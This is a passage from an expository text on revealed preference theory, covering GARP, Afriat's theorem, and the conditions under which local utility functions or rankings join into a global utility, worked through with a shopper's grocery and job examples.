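*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) points out that when an agent's choices conflict only in longer cycles, some complete preference still fits them, but it cannot be transitive. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) represent such an agent by giving each pairwise choice its own "local" utility function, even though no single function covers all of her choices.

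### Running the test

GARP covers chains of every length, but a computer doesn't have to list them all. There are three steps:

1. For every pair of trips t and s, calculate p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t, the extra cost of bundle s at the prices of trip t. Mark x_t R x_s if the result is zero or negative, and x_t P x_s if it is negative.
2. Find the *transitive closure* of R, which links two bundles whenever a chain leads from one to the other. To do this, take each trip k in turn, and whenever there are links from t to k and from k to s, add a link from t to s.
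3. Look for a pair in which the closure links x_t to x_s, but x_s P x_t. The data satisfy GARP if and only if there is no such pair.

With T trips, the second step takes about T³ operations. For a thousand trips, that is about a billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

The result depends only on the signs of the extra costs, as *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) also shows in a geometric version of the test. In Maria's cycle of rice, pasta and potatoes, a saving of one cent per kilo would give the same result as a saving of one euro. So the test doesn't distinguish a small slip from a serious inconsistency, and measuring how serious a violation is requires other tools.

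The observer doesn't need to know the quantities either. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) restates GARP in terms of budget shares and relative prices. To check whether Maria could have afforded May's shopping in June, we can multiply each good's share of May's spending by the ratio of its June price to its May price, add up the results, and divide by the ratio of her total spending in June to that in May. She could have afforded it if the answer is at most 1.

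### Afriat's theorem

It is obvious that a utility maximiser who always wants more will satisfy GARP. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the converse, which is more surprising. For a finite number of purchases at positive prices, *Afriat's theorem* says that these four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference rationalises the data.
2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. There are numbers U_t, and positive numbers λ_t, such that U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for all trips s and t.
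4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalises the data.

The *Afriat inequalities* in the third statement come from the ordinary conditions for an optimum. Suppose the agent has a smooth, concave utility function. Its graph never rises above the tangent plane at any point. At a bundle where she buys some of every good, the slopes of that plane must be proportional to prices, since otherwise she could gain by moving money from one good to another. The plane at x_t is therefore U_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t), where λ_t is the utility of an extra euro, and the inequality is the condition that her utility from x_s is not above that plane. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) describes the inequalities as fitting the data to first-order conditions.

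If we have numbers that satisfy the inequalities, we can build the utility function by taking the lowest of the planes at each point:

U(x) = min over t of [U_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)].

This function is continuous, strictly increasing and concave because each of the planes is. It also makes each purchase optimal. At x_t, the plane for trip t has height U_t, and the inequalities ensure that no other plane is lower there, so U(x_t) = U_t. Any bundle z that she could have afforded on trip t has an extra cost p_t·(z − x_t) of zero or less, so the plane for trip t is at most U_t high at z. U(z) can't be higher than that plane, so z is no better than x_t.

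Now let's try this on two shopping trips. On Monday, rice costs 1 euro a kilo and beans cost 2, and Maria buys 3 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. On Tuesday the prices are the other way round, and she buys 1 kilo of rice and 3 of beans. She spends 5 euros each day, and the other day's bundle would have cost 7, so neither bundle is revealed preferred to the other. If we set both utilities to 0 and both values of λ to 1, the inequalities hold, and the utility of x kilos of rice and y kilos of beans is

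min{x + 2y − 5, 2x + y − 5}.

This rationalises both choices and ranks them equal, at 0. But we could also set Tuesday's utility to 1, which gives

min{x + 2y − 5, 2x + y − 4}.

This function also rationalises both choices. The highest utility she could reach on Monday was 0, which she gets from 3 kilos of rice and 1 of beans. On Tuesday it was 1, which she gets from 1 kilo of rice and 3 of beans, so the function ranks Tuesday's bundle higher. By symmetry, min{x + 2y − 4, 2x + y − 5} also rationalises both choices but ranks Monday's bundle higher. The two choices therefore don't determine how she ranks the bundles.

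The data constrain the size of any difference even less. With both values of λ at 1, Tuesday's utility can be anything from 2 below Monday's to 2 above it, and larger values of λ allow a gap of any size. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which uses Afriat's theorem to infer an agent's objective from its behaviour, stresses that the reconstructed utility is ordinal and not unique.

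The function may also have implausibly many ties. Under min{x + 2y − 5, 2x + y − 5}, Maria would have been just as happy on Monday with 5 kilos of rice and no beans. If the data satisfy SARP, we can remove such ties by choosing numbers that make the inequalities strict and bending each plane slightly downwards away from its own bundle, so that each purchase is the only best choice. SARP does not guarantee a smooth utility function, however. If Maria bought the same bundle, with some of everything in it, at two different sets of relative prices, any function that explains both trips has a kink there, since a smooth surface can't have two different slopes at one point.

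### Finding the numbers

The harder part of the theorem is showing that GARP guarantees that numbers satisfying the inequalities exist. Dziewulski and colleagues prove this by finding the numbers one bundle at a time, starting from the best. For example, suppose Maria also goes shopping on Wednesday, when rice costs 3 euros a kilo and beans cost 1. She buys 2 kilos of rice and 1.5 of beans. The table shows what each bundle would have cost on each day, in euros.

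| Prices of rice and beans | Monday's bundle (3, 1) | Tuesday's bundle (1, 3) | Wednesday's bundle (2, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: 1 and 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Tuesday: 2 and 1 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Wednesday: 3 and 1 | 10 | 6 | 7.5 |

On Monday she could have afforded Wednesday's bundle, and on Wednesday she could have afforded Tuesday's with money to spare. Monday's bundle is therefore at least as good as Wednesday's, which is strictly better than Tuesday's. No chain leads the other way, so GARP holds.

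We start by giving Monday's bundle a utility of 0 and a λ of 1. The two bundles cost the same on Monday, so Monday's plane has a height of 0 at Wednesday's bundle, and that bundle's utility can't be higher than 0. We therefore give Wednesday's bundle a utility of 0 as well, and a λ of 1 is enough to keep its plane above Monday's utility.

Tuesday's bundle can't be above either of these planes. Monday's has a height of 2 there, and Wednesday's has a height of 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, so Tuesday's utility is −1.5. Now its own plane has to rise fast enough to reach the utilities we have already fixed. Wednesday's bundle cost only 0.5 euros more than Tuesday's at Tuesday's prices, but its utility is 1.5 higher, so λ must be at least 1.5/0.5 = 3. Monday's bundle only requires 1.5/2 = 0.75, so we choose 3. The resulting function is

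U = min{x + 2y − 5, 3x + y − 7.5, 6x + 3y − 16.5}.

This gives Monday's, Wednesday's and Tuesday's bundles utilities of 0, 0 and −1.5.

The procedure could fail in only two places. The first is the calculation of λ, where we divide by the extra cost of a better bundle at the prices of a worse one. That cost is always positive, since otherwise the worse bundle would be revealed at least as good as the better one, and we would not have placed it lower. The second is the comparison of bundles at the same level, which have equally long chains of strictly better bundles above them. We give these bundles the same utility, so the inequalities require that none of them costs less than another at that other bundle's prices. If one did, either it would belong at a lower level, or a chain would lead back from it to the other bundle, which GARP forbids.

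### What more problems settle

Maria could never have afforded both Monday's and Tuesday's bundles on the same day, but Wednesday's trip settled their order by linking them through a third bundle. The data can settle the order of two bundles that an agent has bought only if a chain of choices leads from one to the other. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that if no chain leads from one bundle to another, some preference that fits the data ranks the second strictly above the first.

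In 1982 the economist Hal Varian extended this reasoning to bundles the agent has never bought. A bundle of 1.5 kilos of rice and 2.5 of beans, for example, would have cost 7 euros on Wednesday, when Maria spent 7.5, so it is worse than Wednesday's bundle and therefore worse than Monday's too.

To bound the new bundle from below, Varian asks at what prices the consumer could have bought it without violating GARP. The new bundle is a mixture of one quarter of Monday's bundle and three quarters of Tuesday's, so at any prices its cost is the same weighted average of theirs. If Tuesday's bundle costs at least as much as the mixture, then Monday's costs no more than the mixture. Buying the mixture would then reveal that it is at least as good as Monday's bundle, but we already know that it is worse. So she could only have bought the mixture when Tuesday's bundle was cheaper, which means that the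 mixture is better than Tuesday's bundle.

This argument assumes that she would buy the mixture at some prices, which is true if her utility is concave. An agent who dislikes mixing might never buy it.

The data don't settle how every pair of bundles ranks. Two kilos of each good is better than Wednesday's bundle, because it has the same amount of rice and more beans, but it could be better or worse than Monday's. If she would buy it when beans cost more than rice, it is better than Monday's bundle, because she would be choosing it when Monday's was cheaper. If she would buy it only when rice costs more, the data allow either ranking.

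Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, study an observer who sees more and more of an agent's purchases, which eventually come as close as we like to every bundle in some region. They prove that if the agent strictly prefers one bundle in the region to another, finitely many purchases will reveal this preference. They also show that, after finitely many purchases, the observer can predict the agent's demand at given prices to within any margin of error.

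However, the number of purchases needed depends on the pair of bundles. Any fixed number leaves the ranking of some pairs undetermined, typically those between which she is nearly indifferent.

Kübler and colleagues assume that preferences are smooth, strictly convex and strictly increasing, and that the observer records every purchase without error. Purchases from one region may also reveal nothing about preferences elsewhere. If Maria's income has always been between 1,500 and 2,000 euros a month, we can't infer from her purchases how she would compare two bundles that only a millionaire could afford.

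Their result builds on work by Andreu Mas-Colell. In 1977 he showed that if an agent's preferences are increasing, convex and satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how abruptly they can change, then whenever she strictly prefers one bundle to another, there are prices and incomes at which her purchases would reveal it. In 1978 he showed that if an observer sees more and more purchases, at prices that eventually come close to all possible prices, and at each stage picks any preference that rationalises the purchases so far, these preferences will converge to the agent's true preference. This requires a boundary condition on demand and an "income-Lipschitz" condition, which roughly says that a small change in income can't cause a disproportionately large change in purchases.

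Statistical learning also requires conditions like these. Kübler and colleagues report a 2006 result by Beigman and Vohra on learning a demand function from a random sample so that its predictions are probably approximately correct. If we assume only that preferences are increasing and convex, too many demand functions are possible for this to work, but adding a Lipschitz condition makes it work.

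When the agent chooses between pairs of options instead of from budgets, the options don't have to be bundles of goods, so the convergence result in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* also covers lotteries, menus and streams of consumption over time. Its main condition is *local strictness*, which means that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option x′ near x is strictly better than some option y′ near y. This rules out an agent who is indifferent across a whole region. Without such a condition, the observer could keep assuming complete indifference however much data came in. Local strictness holds if more is always better, because adding a little to x breaks any tie.

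The paper also covers an agent who makes mistakes but, as before, picks the better option more often than not. The observer sees the agent's choices between randomly drawn pairs and selects the preference that disagrees with the fewest choices. With enough data, this estimate converges to the true preference, even if the observer doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes or how the pairs were drawn. This avoids the most unrealistic assumption in the budget results, that every purchase is exactly optimal.

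An observer with a dense sample of an agent's purchases can recover a utility function as well as a ranking. Eberhard, Ralph and Crouzeix (2012) obtain a utility function for the agent's whole demand as the limit of functions that each rationalise finitely many of those purchases.

In 2015 Philip Reny proved that GARP is still necessary and sufficient for an increasing utility function when there are infinitely many purchases, but the function may have to jump, unlike Afriat's. Dziewulski and colleagues adapt one of his examples. When both goods cost 1, the agent buys the bundle (1, 0), so it is at least as good as (0, 1), which costs the same. When the prices are 1 and 2, she buys (3/t, 1 − 2/t) on trips t = 2, 3, 4 and so on, with slightly more to spend each time. On each trip she could have bought any earlier bundle with money left over, so her utility keeps rising, and it is always above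 that of (1, 0). But the bundles approach (0, 1), which is no better than (1, 0), so utility has to drop suddenly at the limit.

### Why linear budgets cannot reveal a taste for extremes

By Afriat's theorem, if any locally non-satiated preference fits a finite set of purchases, then so does a concave utility function. Concavity implies that the agent likes a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one, so it seems odd that assuming it places no further restriction on the purchases.

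For example, an agent with the utility function x² + y² dislikes mixing goods, so with an ordinary budget she spends everything on whichever good is cheaper. An agent with the concave utility function x + y does the same. Their purchases can differ only when both goods cost the same. The first agent then buys only one good, while the second doesn't mind how she divides her money and might make the same purchase. Any record of the first agent's single purchases at fixed prices could therefore have come from the second.

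The observer could tell them apart by finding out everything that the agent would accept. At equal prices, the first agent would accept either extreme but would reject an even split, and no one with a concave utility function would do that. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, prove a version of Richter's theorem along these lines. For ordinary budgets, a strictly increasing and convex preference accounts for exactly what the agent accepts if and only if the congruence axiom holds and she accepts every mixture of bundles that she accepts from the same budget. (A preference is *convex* if a mixture of two bundles is always at least as good as the worse of them. This is slightly weaker than having a concave utility function.)

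### Rationing, discounts and taxes

Many local problems don't have fixed prices. Shops give discounts for buying in bulk, and a progressive tax makes each additional hour of work less rewarding. Let g_t(z) be the cost of a bundle z on trip t, where the cost can be any continuous function that increases with the amount of each good. In 2009 Françoise Forges and Enrico Minelli proved that GARP is still the right test for a continuous and strictly increasing utility function. We just replace the extra cost p_t·(x − x_t) with g_t(x) − g_t(x_t) throughout, including in the formula

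U(x) = min over t of [U_t + λ_t(g_t(x) − g_t(x_t))].

However, the surfaces in this formula may be curved, so U need not be concave, and the data can now refute concavity.

For example, suppose Maria has 8 euros to spend on rice and beans. On one trip, rice costs 2 euros a kilo, beans cost 1, and nobody may buy more than 3 kilos of beans. She buys 4 kilos of rice. On another trip, the prices are swapped and the 3-kilo limit applies to rice instead. She buys 4 kilos of beans. The limits prevent her from buying either bundle on the other trip, so her choices don't form a cycle. The function x² + y², where x and y are the kilos of rice and beans, rationalises both choices.

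But no increasing, convex preference does. On each trip she could have bought 2 kilos of each good and had 2 euros left, so both of her purchases must be strictly better than that bundle. Yet the bundle is an even mixture of her two purchases, so it must be at least as good as the worse of them. With ordinary prices, this would have violated GARP, because if the mixture had been cheaper than what she bought on each trip, the other purchase would have been cheaper still.

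Quah and Tang turn this reasoning into a general test, which can be applied to any set of bundles that the agent chose. If her preference is convex, every mixture of these bundles is at least as good as the worst one in the set. So is any bundle she revealed to be at least as good as one of those mixtures, any mixture of such bundles, and so on. If each bundle in the set is revealed strictly better than something in this enlarged collection, then none of them can be the worst, which is impossible. Quah and Tang prove that a convex and strictly increasing preference exists if and only if no set of chosen bundles leads to this contradiction.

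If the agent chose n different bundles, there are 2ⁿ − 1 sets to check, but their algorithm needs at most n checks. It starts with all n bundles, removes every bundle that could be the worst, and repeats this with the rest. The data pass if every bundle is eventually removed, and fail if some remain but none can be removed. In the example with limits on rice and beans, the data fail at the first check because neither purchase can be the worse one.

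GARP is still enough for a convex preference when the bundles outside each budget form a convex set, as they do with bulk discounts, where the price per kilo falls with the amount. Rosa Matzkin proved a result of this kind in 1991, and Quah and Tang extend it to infinitely many observations and to choices that may involve ties.

However, the convex preference may have to be discontinuous. Quah and Tang give an example with two purchases that fit an increasing, convex preference but no continuous one. The example also disproves part of a 2014 theorem by Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, under which any data fitting a suitable quasi-concave utility function would also fit a continuous and concave one.

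### Indivisible goods and other kinds of options

A rational agent can also violate GARP. Suppose Maria can buy only whole units of two goods and has 3 euros on each of two shopping trips. On the first trip the goods cost 3 and 2 euros, and she buys one unit of the first good. On the second they cost 2 and 3 euros, and she buys one unit of the second good. Each time she could have bought the other good for less, so her choices violate GARP. But the utility function x + y rationalises both choices, because she could afford only one item on each trip, likes the two goods equally, and had no use for the euro she would have saved.

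Matthew Polisson and John Quah showed in 2013 that the problem disappears if she can also spend the euro on a divisible good, even one the observer never sees. Whenever she can get the same satisfaction for less, she does so and spends the difference on the divisible good. Maria saves part of her income, so GARP is a fair test of her purchases of bicycles and washing machines.

When options aren't bundles of goods, "more is better" may make no sense, so the observer needs another source of strict comparisons. In 2017 Hiroki Nishimura, Efe Ok and John Quah showed that any *dominance* relation can supply them, meaning any transitive rule that ranks some options as clearly at least as good as others. An agent who chooses x when z was available reveals that x is at least as good as everything z dominates, and strictly better than everything z strictly dominates. The observer again checks for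 a cycle of comparisons with a strict link. If there is none, some complete ranking respects the dominance relation and fits all the choices. To get a continuous utility function as well, Nishimura, Ok and Quah assume finitely many observations, closed and bounded sets of options (more generally, compact ones), a continuous dominance relation and a mild condition on the space of options.

A single choice can fail this test. Suppose Maria can bet on a fair coin by buying claims that pay 1 euro on heads, at 2 euros each, or claims that pay 1 euro on tails, at 1 euro each. She has 2 euros and buys one claim on heads. She could have bought two claims on tails, which would give her the same chance of winning twice as much. If we assume that nobody prefers a smaller prize with the same probability, no utility function explains her choice. Without that assumption, Afriat's theorem supplies a well-behaved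 utility function that does, because a single purchase can't violate GARP.

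## Joining local utility functions where their domains overlap

Suppose that for each local problem we know the agent's complete ranking of the options, or a utility function on them, and not just her choice. We want to know whether a single global utility function fits all of these local rankings or functions. In this section, the *domain* of a local problem is the set of options that its ranking or function covers.

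Local utility functions are easy to join if they have equal values wherever their domains overlap. Let u be a function on a domain A and v a function on a domain B, with u(x) = v(x) for every option x in both. Let U equal u on A and v on B. U is well defined because no option receives two different values, and it is the only function on the union of A and B that restricts to both u and v. The same construction works for any number of domains, provided that each pair of local functions agrees wherever their domains overlap. Maximising U in any local problem gives the local solution, because U equals the local function there.

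Mathematicians call this the *sheaf property*. A class of objects has it if local objects that agree on their overlaps always join into exactly one object of the same class. Continuous functions on open sets have the property. Schmid (2025) proves this in *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems* by showing that near every point the joined function equals one of the local functions, so it is continuous there. Constant functions don't have the property. If one function is 0 on a set and another is 1 on a separate set, there is no overlap on which they could disagree, but the joined function isn't constant.

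Jean Leray laid the foundations of sheaf theory in a prisoner-of-war camp in Austria (Ayzenberg, Gebhart and colleagues, *Sheaf theory*, 2025). The next section describes how Tohmé applies the theory to local problems themselves.

The joined function is defined only on the union of the domains, which may be a small part of the whole space. The domains of Maria's local problems are three lines that cross at her usual plan. Her three local functions all equal 0 there, so they can be joined, but the joined function has no values for plans that change two amounts at once. The functions U and V from the first section both extend it.

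More commonly, local utility functions differ where their domains overlap even when the agent is consistent, because their scales are arbitrary. We then have to ask whether changing the scales can make the functions agree.

### Joining rankings

With ordinal utilities, only the rankings matter. Two local rankings agree if they order their shared options the same way, and they can then be combined, without changing either, into one ranking of all the options in the two domains.

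To prove this, we draw a link from x to y whenever either ranking puts x at least as high as y, and suppose some links form a cycle that includes a strict link. Wherever two consecutive links come from the same ranking, we replace them with a single link, which is strict if either of the old ones was. If this leaves links from only one ranking, that ranking puts an option above itself, which is impossible. Otherwise the links alternate between the two rankings, so every option left in the cycle belongs to both domains. The rankings are identical on these options, so each contains the whole cycle, which is again impossible. Since there is no such cycle, we can fill in the missing comparisons by Szpilrajn's theorem.

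Overlapping local rankings can usually be joined in several ways. Suppose Maria ranks her weekday breakfasts as toast, porridge, eggs, and her weekend breakfasts as toast, fruit, eggs. The joint ranking starts with toast and ends with eggs, but porridge could be above fruit, below it or level with it. If there were ten weekday breakfasts and ten different weekend ones between toast and eggs, there would be 184,756 possible joint rankings, even without ties.

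The result extends to any number of domains whose overlaps form a tree, meaning that we can order the domains so that all the options a new domain shares with earlier ones lie in a single earlier domain. Suppose we have already joined the earlier rankings. By assumption, the new domain's ranking agrees with that single earlier domain's ranking on the options they share, so the proof for two domains applies again. Maria's three lines form a tree because they all cross at one plan.

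For agreeing rankings to fail to join, the overlaps therefore have to form a loop. The smallest failure is the cycle of three menus from the previous section, with a over b, b over c and c over a. Each pair of menus shares only one plan, so their rankings can't disagree on the overlap. But a loop doesn't always make failure possible. If there are four plans and four domains, each leaving out a different plan, the overlaps don't form a tree, yet rankings that agree on them always join. Every pair of plans lies in some domain, so the combined ranking compares them all. Every set of three also lies in some domain, so the combined ranking is transitive, because transitivity is a condition on three options at a time.

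For strict rankings, one test covers every pattern of overlaps. Sargsyan (2025), in *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts*, draws an arrow from a to b whenever some local ranking puts a above b, and proves that a joint ranking exists if and only if the arrows contain no cycle. With five rankings of 12 options, the test took a computer about a millisecond, while trying all 479 million possible orders would have taken an estimated 2.7 minutes. Counting the joint rankings is much harder than finding one. It is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of other counting problems.

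When we join rankings one at a time, filling in missing comparisons too early can create contradictions that weren't in the data. For example, we might decide that Maria ranks porridge above fruit, and a third problem might then show that she prefers fruit. Sargsyan avoids this by keeping every order that fits the rankings joined so far, so the final result doesn't depend on which rankings are joined first.

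Agreement is better evidence of a common source when the overlap is large. Two random rankings of three shared options agree one time in six, but two rankings that share only one option always agree.

### Matching units around a loop

Cardinal utilities contain more information, so they are harder to join, but the result is closer to unique. Suppose the domains A and B share two options, x and y, that aren't tied. The *conversion factor* from A to B is the utility difference between them on B's scale divided by the difference on A's scale:

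k_AB = [u_B(x) − u_B(y)] / [u_A(x) − u_A(y)].

If the shared options fall at three or more levels of utility, every pair of options at different levels must give the same scale factor. Otherwise no change of zero and unit can make the two functions equal on the overlap.

Conversion factors behave like exchange rates. If we convert a utility difference from A's scale to B's, then to C's, then back to A's, we should end up with the number we started with. To see why, suppose a joint utility exists, and that we get it by multiplying the local functions by positive numbers m_A, m_B and m_C and shifting them. For the differences to match on the overlaps, we need

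m_A = m_B k_AB, m_B = m_C k_BC and m_C = m_A k_CA.

Multiplying these equations together and cancelling gives k_AB k_BC k_CA = 1. The same argument works for longer loops.

Here is a case that fails. Maria has six weekly plans, and three local problems each cover four of them.

| Local problem | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | Plan 4 | Plan 5 | Plan 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | – | – | 5 | 7 |
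| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | – | – |
| C | – | – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A and B share plans 1 and 2, which are 2 units apart in A and 1 unit apart in B, so the factor from A to B is 1/2. Plans 3 and 4 give a factor of 1 from B to C, and plans 5 and 6 give a factor of 1 from C to A. The product of the three factors is 1/2 rather than 1, so no joint utility exists. The step from plan 1 to plan 2 is worth as much as the step from 5 to 6 in A, and as much as the step from 3 to 4 in B, but in C the step from 5 to 6 is worth twice the step from 3 to 4. All three problems prefer the higher-numbered plans, so their rankings are consistent and ordinal data alone would not reveal the contradiction.

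The zeros have to match as well as the units. If plan 6 had a utility of 3 in C, the factor from C to A would be 2 and the product would be 1. In A's units, the values in both B and C would then be 0, 2, 4 and 6. C agrees with B about plans 3 and 4 only if we add 4 to C's values, but that puts plans 5 and 6 at 8 and 10, while A has them at 5 and 7.

The shifts must pass a similar loop test. Once the units match, the shift on each overlap is how much higher the next scale is. It is 0 from A to B, −4 from B to C, and 1 from C to A. A joint utility exists only if the shifts add up to 0, and here they add up to −3. If plans 5 and 6 had values of 8 and 10 in A, the last shift would be 4 and the three functions would join.

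Sometimes the units are fixed from the start, for instance when every local utility is the amount of money the agent would pay. Then we need only the test for shifts, and one shared option per overlap is enough to measure each shift. If b is worth 3 euros more than a in one problem, and c is worth 2 euros more than b in another, then c must be worth 5 euros more than a in any problem that contains both.

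We only have to check some of the loops. With n domains, we can pick n − 1 overlaps that connect them all without forming a loop, and use these to set the scales. Each remaining overlap then closes one loop, which we check. If all of these loops are consistent, so is every other loop. Schmid explains that sheaf *cohomology* is a general theory of such obstructions, and measures how far local data are from fitting together.

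An overlap with only one option, or with only tied options, does not determine the conversion factor. Maria's three lines meet in a single plan, so we can multiply her savings function by ten and the three functions still join. This is why the function W from the first section fits the same local rankings as U.

An agent can settle the units by including the same two options in every local problem and giving them utilities of 0 and 1. All the conversion factors are then 1, although the functions still have to agree on any other shared options. Prasad (2023), in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint*, uses a similar device for an agent whose preferences between lotteries depend on what she has learned. She may have an expected-utility function for each region of possible states of knowledge, but the functions may not join if she calibrates them with different lotteries in different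 regions. Prasad therefore assumes that the agent ranks one particular pair of lotteries the same way everywhere, except in regions where she is indifferent between all lotteries.

Once the scales match, a joint cardinal utility can rank options that the agent never compared. Suppose toast has utility 1 and eggs have utility 0 in both of Maria's breakfast problems. If porridge has utility 0.6 in one problem and fruit has utility 0.3 in the other, the joined function ranks porridge above fruit. This prediction assumes that a joint utility exists, and offering her both on the same morning could refute it.

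### When local additivity is not enough

Additive utilities should be good candidates for joining, since they are cardinal even without lotteries. Suppose an agent has one complete ranking of a continuous space of options, and every option lies inside a small box where an additive utility represents her ranking. Neighbouring boxes overlap, so the utility units in one box fix the units in the next. Does an additive utility then represent the whole ranking?

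Local utility functions can be joined into a global one if the agent can combine any amount of one good with any amount of the others. Many economists assumed that the same was true of other domains. Wakker (1993), in *Additive representations on rank-ordered sets II. The topological approach*, sets out the usual proof and explains its mistakes. The proof starts with the utility function on one box, rescales the function on a neighbouring box to match it, and continues until the boxes cover the domain. Wakker found versions of this argument in papers on decision theory from the late 1980s and in papers on functional equations from as early as 1959.

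One of his counterexamples has a U-shaped domain made of three rectangles:

- In the left arm, x₁ is between 0 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 2.
- In the base, x₁ is between 2 and 5 and x₂ is between −3 and 0.
- In the right arm, x₁ is between 4 and 7 and x₂ is between −1 and 2.

The agent's utility is x₁ + 2x₂ in the part of the right arm where x₂ is positive, and x₁ + x₂ everywhere else. This utility is additive on the left arm and base together, and on the base and right arm together. But raising x₂ from 0 to 1 is worth one unit of good 1 in the left arm and two units in the right arm. An additive utility has only one function for good 2, so it can't fit both arms.

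This is another loop with factors of 1, 1 and 1/2. The base matches both the left arm and the right arm. The arms have no options in common, but they share values of x₂, and their scales for x₂ differ by a factor of two.

*From local to global additive representation* (Chateauneuf and Wakker, 1993) gives a counterexample with a different problem. Near every option, x₁ + x₂ represents the agent's preferences. The sum is 0.2 at both (−1.4, 1.6) and (1.6, −1.4), yet the agent strictly prefers the first.

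This can happen even on an L-shaped domain. Suppose Maria has lost her job, and let x₁ and x₂ be the pay and free time that other jobs offer, measured from what she had before. Each can take any value between −2 and 2, but at least one is always negative because no job on offer matches her old one on both counts. Her utility is (x₁ + x₂)/2 for jobs that pay more than her old one and have x₁ + x₂ > 0, and x₁ + x₂ for all other jobs. The job with more free time, (−1.4, 1.6), then has a utility of 0.2, and the better-paid job, (1.6, −1.4), has a utility of 0.1.

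Maria trades pay for free time one to one whatever job she starts from, and x₁ + x₂ ranks all sufficiently similar jobs correctly. But the jobs she likes better than her old one form two separate groups, one with more pay and one with more free time. To get from one group to the other by small changes, we would have to pass through jobs she likes less than her old one. Her local comparisons therefore don't determine how the two groups compare. Any additive utility that fits her local comparisons must be x₁ + x₂, up to the choice of zeros and unit, and that function compares the groups incorrectly.

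### Three conditions that make it work

Chateauneuf and Wakker assume that preferences are continuous and increasing in each good. They prove that local additivity then implies a global additive utility on an open domain if three conditions hold. Uzi Segal had used the same conditions in 1991 for a narrower class of spaces.

1. *The domain is connected.* If it had two separate pieces, no chain of overlapping boxes would lead from one to the other, and we couldn't match their scales.
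2. *Every slice is connected.* A slice consists of all the options with a given amount of one good. This condition prevents distant parts of the domain from requiring different functions for the same good. The U-shaped domain violates it because the slice with x₂ = 1 has one piece in each arm.
3. *Every indifference class is connected.* This prevents the additive function from giving different values to equally good options. Maria's jobs violate it: those with a utility of 0.2 lie on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.2 if they offer more free time, and on the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.4 if they offer more pay.

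The resulting utility function is continuous, and it is unique up to a common unit and a separate zero for each good.

Chateauneuf and Wakker also add one box at a time, but they check what the mistaken proof assumed. A new box may overlap the covered region in several separate places, and each might need a different conversion factor. So they match the new box to one of the old boxes. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so the usual uniqueness result for additive utilities gives a single conversion factor there.

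The next step is to show that the new box also agrees with the rest of the covered region. For good 1, the match makes the old and new functions for x₁ equal on some interval. Suppose they are equal up to some value s. Since the slice x₁ = s is connected, a finite chain of overlapping boxes leads along it from the covered region to the new box. Every box in the chain contains values of x₁ slightly above and below s, and from each box to the next the functions for x₁ differ only by a change of zero and unit. The old and new functions therefore differ only by such a change near s. Since they are equal just below s, they must also be equal just above it. Repeating this argument extends the match to every value of x₁ that the covered region and the new box share.

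Because the domain is connected, the process can stop only when the boxes cover all of it. This gives an additive function, but it might still rank some pairs of options incorrectly, as x₁ + x₂ did with Maria's jobs. Inside each box, equally good options have equal values, so the function has a single value along each connected indifference class. Better classes have higher values, because the function rises with preference inside every box and we can move from one class to a better one through a series of boxes.

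The conditions on slices and indifference classes have the same form. If we write an additive utility as v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) − U = 0, the utility level U acts as one more coordinate, and an indifference class is a slice on which U is fixed. Chateauneuf and Wakker use this symmetry to turn their counterexample for indifference classes into counterexamples for slices.

All three conditions hold when the agent can combine any amounts of the goods. They also hold on *rank-ordered* sets, where x₁ is at least as good as x₂, which is at least as good as x₃, and so on. These sets matter in theories of choice under uncertainty where an outcome's weight depends on its rank.

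Convexity isn't enough, because a convex domain and its slices are connected but its indifference classes may be in several pieces. Suppose an agent has the utility function x₁² + x₂² and can have any positive x₁ and x₂ that add up to less than 2. The options with a utility of 3 then form two arcs, one near (2, 0) and the other near (0, 2), because an even split always gives her a utility of less than 2. As with the two groups of jobs, we could lower the utilities above 2 near one corner without changing any local comparison.

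The usual axioms don't rule out these problems either. Wakker constructs an example with three goods on a domain made of three boxes. The preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and they satisfy the independence condition that would guarantee an additive utility if all combinations were available. They have a local additive utility everywhere but no global additive utility.

### Options on the edge of the domain

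The theorem applies to open domains, which don't include their edges. We can usually find the utility of an option on the edge by taking the limit of the utilities of nearby options, but sometimes the limit is infinite. Suppose an agent ranks options by the product x₁x₂, and can have any positive amounts of both goods or none of either. The additive version, ln x₁ + ln x₂, works for all positive amounts but goes to minus infinity as both amounts approach zero. Changing the unit and zeros doesn't make this limit finite, so no additive utility can assign a value to the worst option, (0, 0), and still rank it below the others.

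The overall utility can also stay finite while its additive terms become infinite. Suppose someone ranks jobs by pay per hour, so that the additive utility is ln(pay) − ln(hours), and that as the hours approach zero, the range of jobs narrows and the hourly rate approaches 1 euro. We can then include the option of no work and no pay, and rank it level with a job that pays 1 euro an hour. This option has utility 0, but as jobs approach it, the pay term goes to minus infinity and the hours term goes to plus infinity. Chateauneuf and Wakker give an example of this kind with a domain shaped like the Eiffel Tower.

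They also show when the theorem extends to options on the edge of the domain. For an option with n goods, the equation U = v₁ + … + vₙ contains n + 1 quantities. If all but one of them also occur at options inside the domain, those are finite, so the remaining one must be finite too. We can then use this option's values in the same way to deal with other options. The theorem extends to every option we can reach by repeating this step, provided each option on the edge is a limit of options inside the domain. In rank-ordered sets, this leaves out at most the very best and very worst options.

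### Joining scales through equally good outcomes

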